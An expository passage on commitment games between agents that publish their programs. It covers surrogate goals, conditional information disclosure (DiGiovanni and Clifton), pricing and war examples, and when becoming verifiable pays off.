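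A surrogate goal is another safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent gives its successor a new aversion to something that its designer considers harmless, such as a certain pattern of lights. The successor must give in to threats involving the lights exactly as often as it would have given in to threats of real damage, because one of the parties would have a reason to refuse the change if it made the successor more or less stubborn. If displaying the lights is slightly easier for the threatener than doing real damage, he will threaten to display them instead, and nobody suffers real damage if he carries out the threat.

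### Disclosing private information

Publishing a program can reveal more than a commitment. Suppose a seller's program contains the lowest price she will accept, which is either $200 or $700. The item is worth $900 to the buyer, who makes a single offer. If he thinks $700 is 80% likely, he offers $700, since that gains him $200 for certain, while an offer of $200 would gain him $140 on average. A seller whose lowest price is $200 therefore makes $500. If the buyer can read her program, he offers $200 and she makes nothing.

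But secrecy can also prevent sales that would benefit both sides. If the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $200 or $700, an offer of $200 gains the buyer $350 on average and an offer of $700 only $200. He therefore offers $200, and there is no sale if her minimum is $700. Both would do better if he paid $50 more than her true minimum. His average gain would be $400, and she would make $50 instead of nothing. But if he had to take her word for it, a seller with a minimum of $200 would claim that it was $700.

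Economists call an arrangement incentive compatible if nobody gains by lying about private information, which isn't true of the arrangement with the $50 bonus. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), by Françoise Forges, shows that equilibrium payoffs must be incentive compatible when players can make conditional commitments but can't disclose information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove the condition by letting each program disclose its owner's verified private information only to players who have submitted the agreed programs. The programs then carry out the agreed plan. If a player submits a different program, the others punish him. In the example, the seller's program reveals her minimum only to a buyer's program that is bound to add the $50.

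With these programs, the players can reach any outcome they could jointly produce, as long as each player, whatever his private information, expects at least the payoff the others could hold him to while keeping their own information from him. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that players share a source of random numbers, start with the same beliefs about what each might know, and can't fake what they disclose.

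Unconditional disclosure is sometimes enough, because others may take silence as a bad sign. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from research on war to show how such disclosure can fail. Country 1 offers to divide a territory worth 100, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 may be weak or strong, and it also has a vulnerability that inspectors would discover while assessing its strength. Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10, and Country 2 wins 70% of the time if strong and 20% if weak. War is then worth 60 to a strong Country 2 and 10 to a weak one. If Country 1 considers both equally likely, it does best to offer 10, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

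A strong Country 2 gains nothing by admitting inspectors unconditionally. Country 1 would raise its offer to 60, which is no better than war, and would then attack the weak point. If Country 2 admits inspectors only when Country 1 is bound to offer 70 and not to attack, both countries do better. Country 2 gets 70 instead of 60, and Country 1 keeps 30 instead of the 20 it could expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program that works without comparing the programs' texts. It extends the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent. When ε is 1%, a player who deviates from it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

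Anyone who reads a program to check its disclosure rule may also see the information the rule is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest publishing the code for the strategy and keeping the private data in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that lets out only what both agents have agreed to disclose. Both parties would then have to trust the box, which raises the same problems as attestation. They would still have to choose among many efficient outcomes.

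### Becoming verifiable when others are not

Publishing a program is optional, and whether it benefits an agent that cannot read the other party depends on the game and on the program. In the table, the opponent reads the published program and then does whatever is best for him. The $50 in the third and fourth rows assumes that the players would divide the money equally if neither could commit.

| Game | Published program | Payoff if unreadable | Payoff if readable |
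|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Unconditional cooperator | 0 | −1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | FairBot | 0 | 0 |
| Dividing $100 | Takes whatever is left | $50 | $1 |
| Dividing $100 | Always demands $90 | $50 | $90 |
| Sale, high minimum 80% likely | Reveals a minimum of $200 | $500 | $0 |
| Hitchhiker | Pays $1,000 in town | Dies in the desert | Survives, pays $1,000 |

If only one party in a negotiation has a program that the other can read, that party can do very well, provided that its program can't be changed and the other side reads it before committing. When two parties are splitting $100 and the opponent has already locked in a demand of more than $10, publishing a demand for $90 leaves both with nothing. A commitment that the opponent never sees carries the same risk and can't influence him.

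In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot's owner risks nothing by publishing its program but gains only from opponents that are also readable. Suppose being readable lowers his payoff by k per game. He gets 2 from each readable conditional cooperator and would otherwise get 0, so publishing raises his average payoff only if such opponents make up more than k/2 of those he meets. If k is 0.2, they must make up more than one in ten. The first agents to become verifiable may therefore lose by it, even if everyone would gain once enough others did the same.

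The hitchhiker doesn't have to wait for others, because the driver acts first and only needs to predict what he will do. He should avoid letting her read how much he would pay to survive. A separate payment program that can release $1,000 and no more would prove his promise without revealing the most he would pay. It would also give the driver no reason to ask for more, unless she had already committed to a higher fare.
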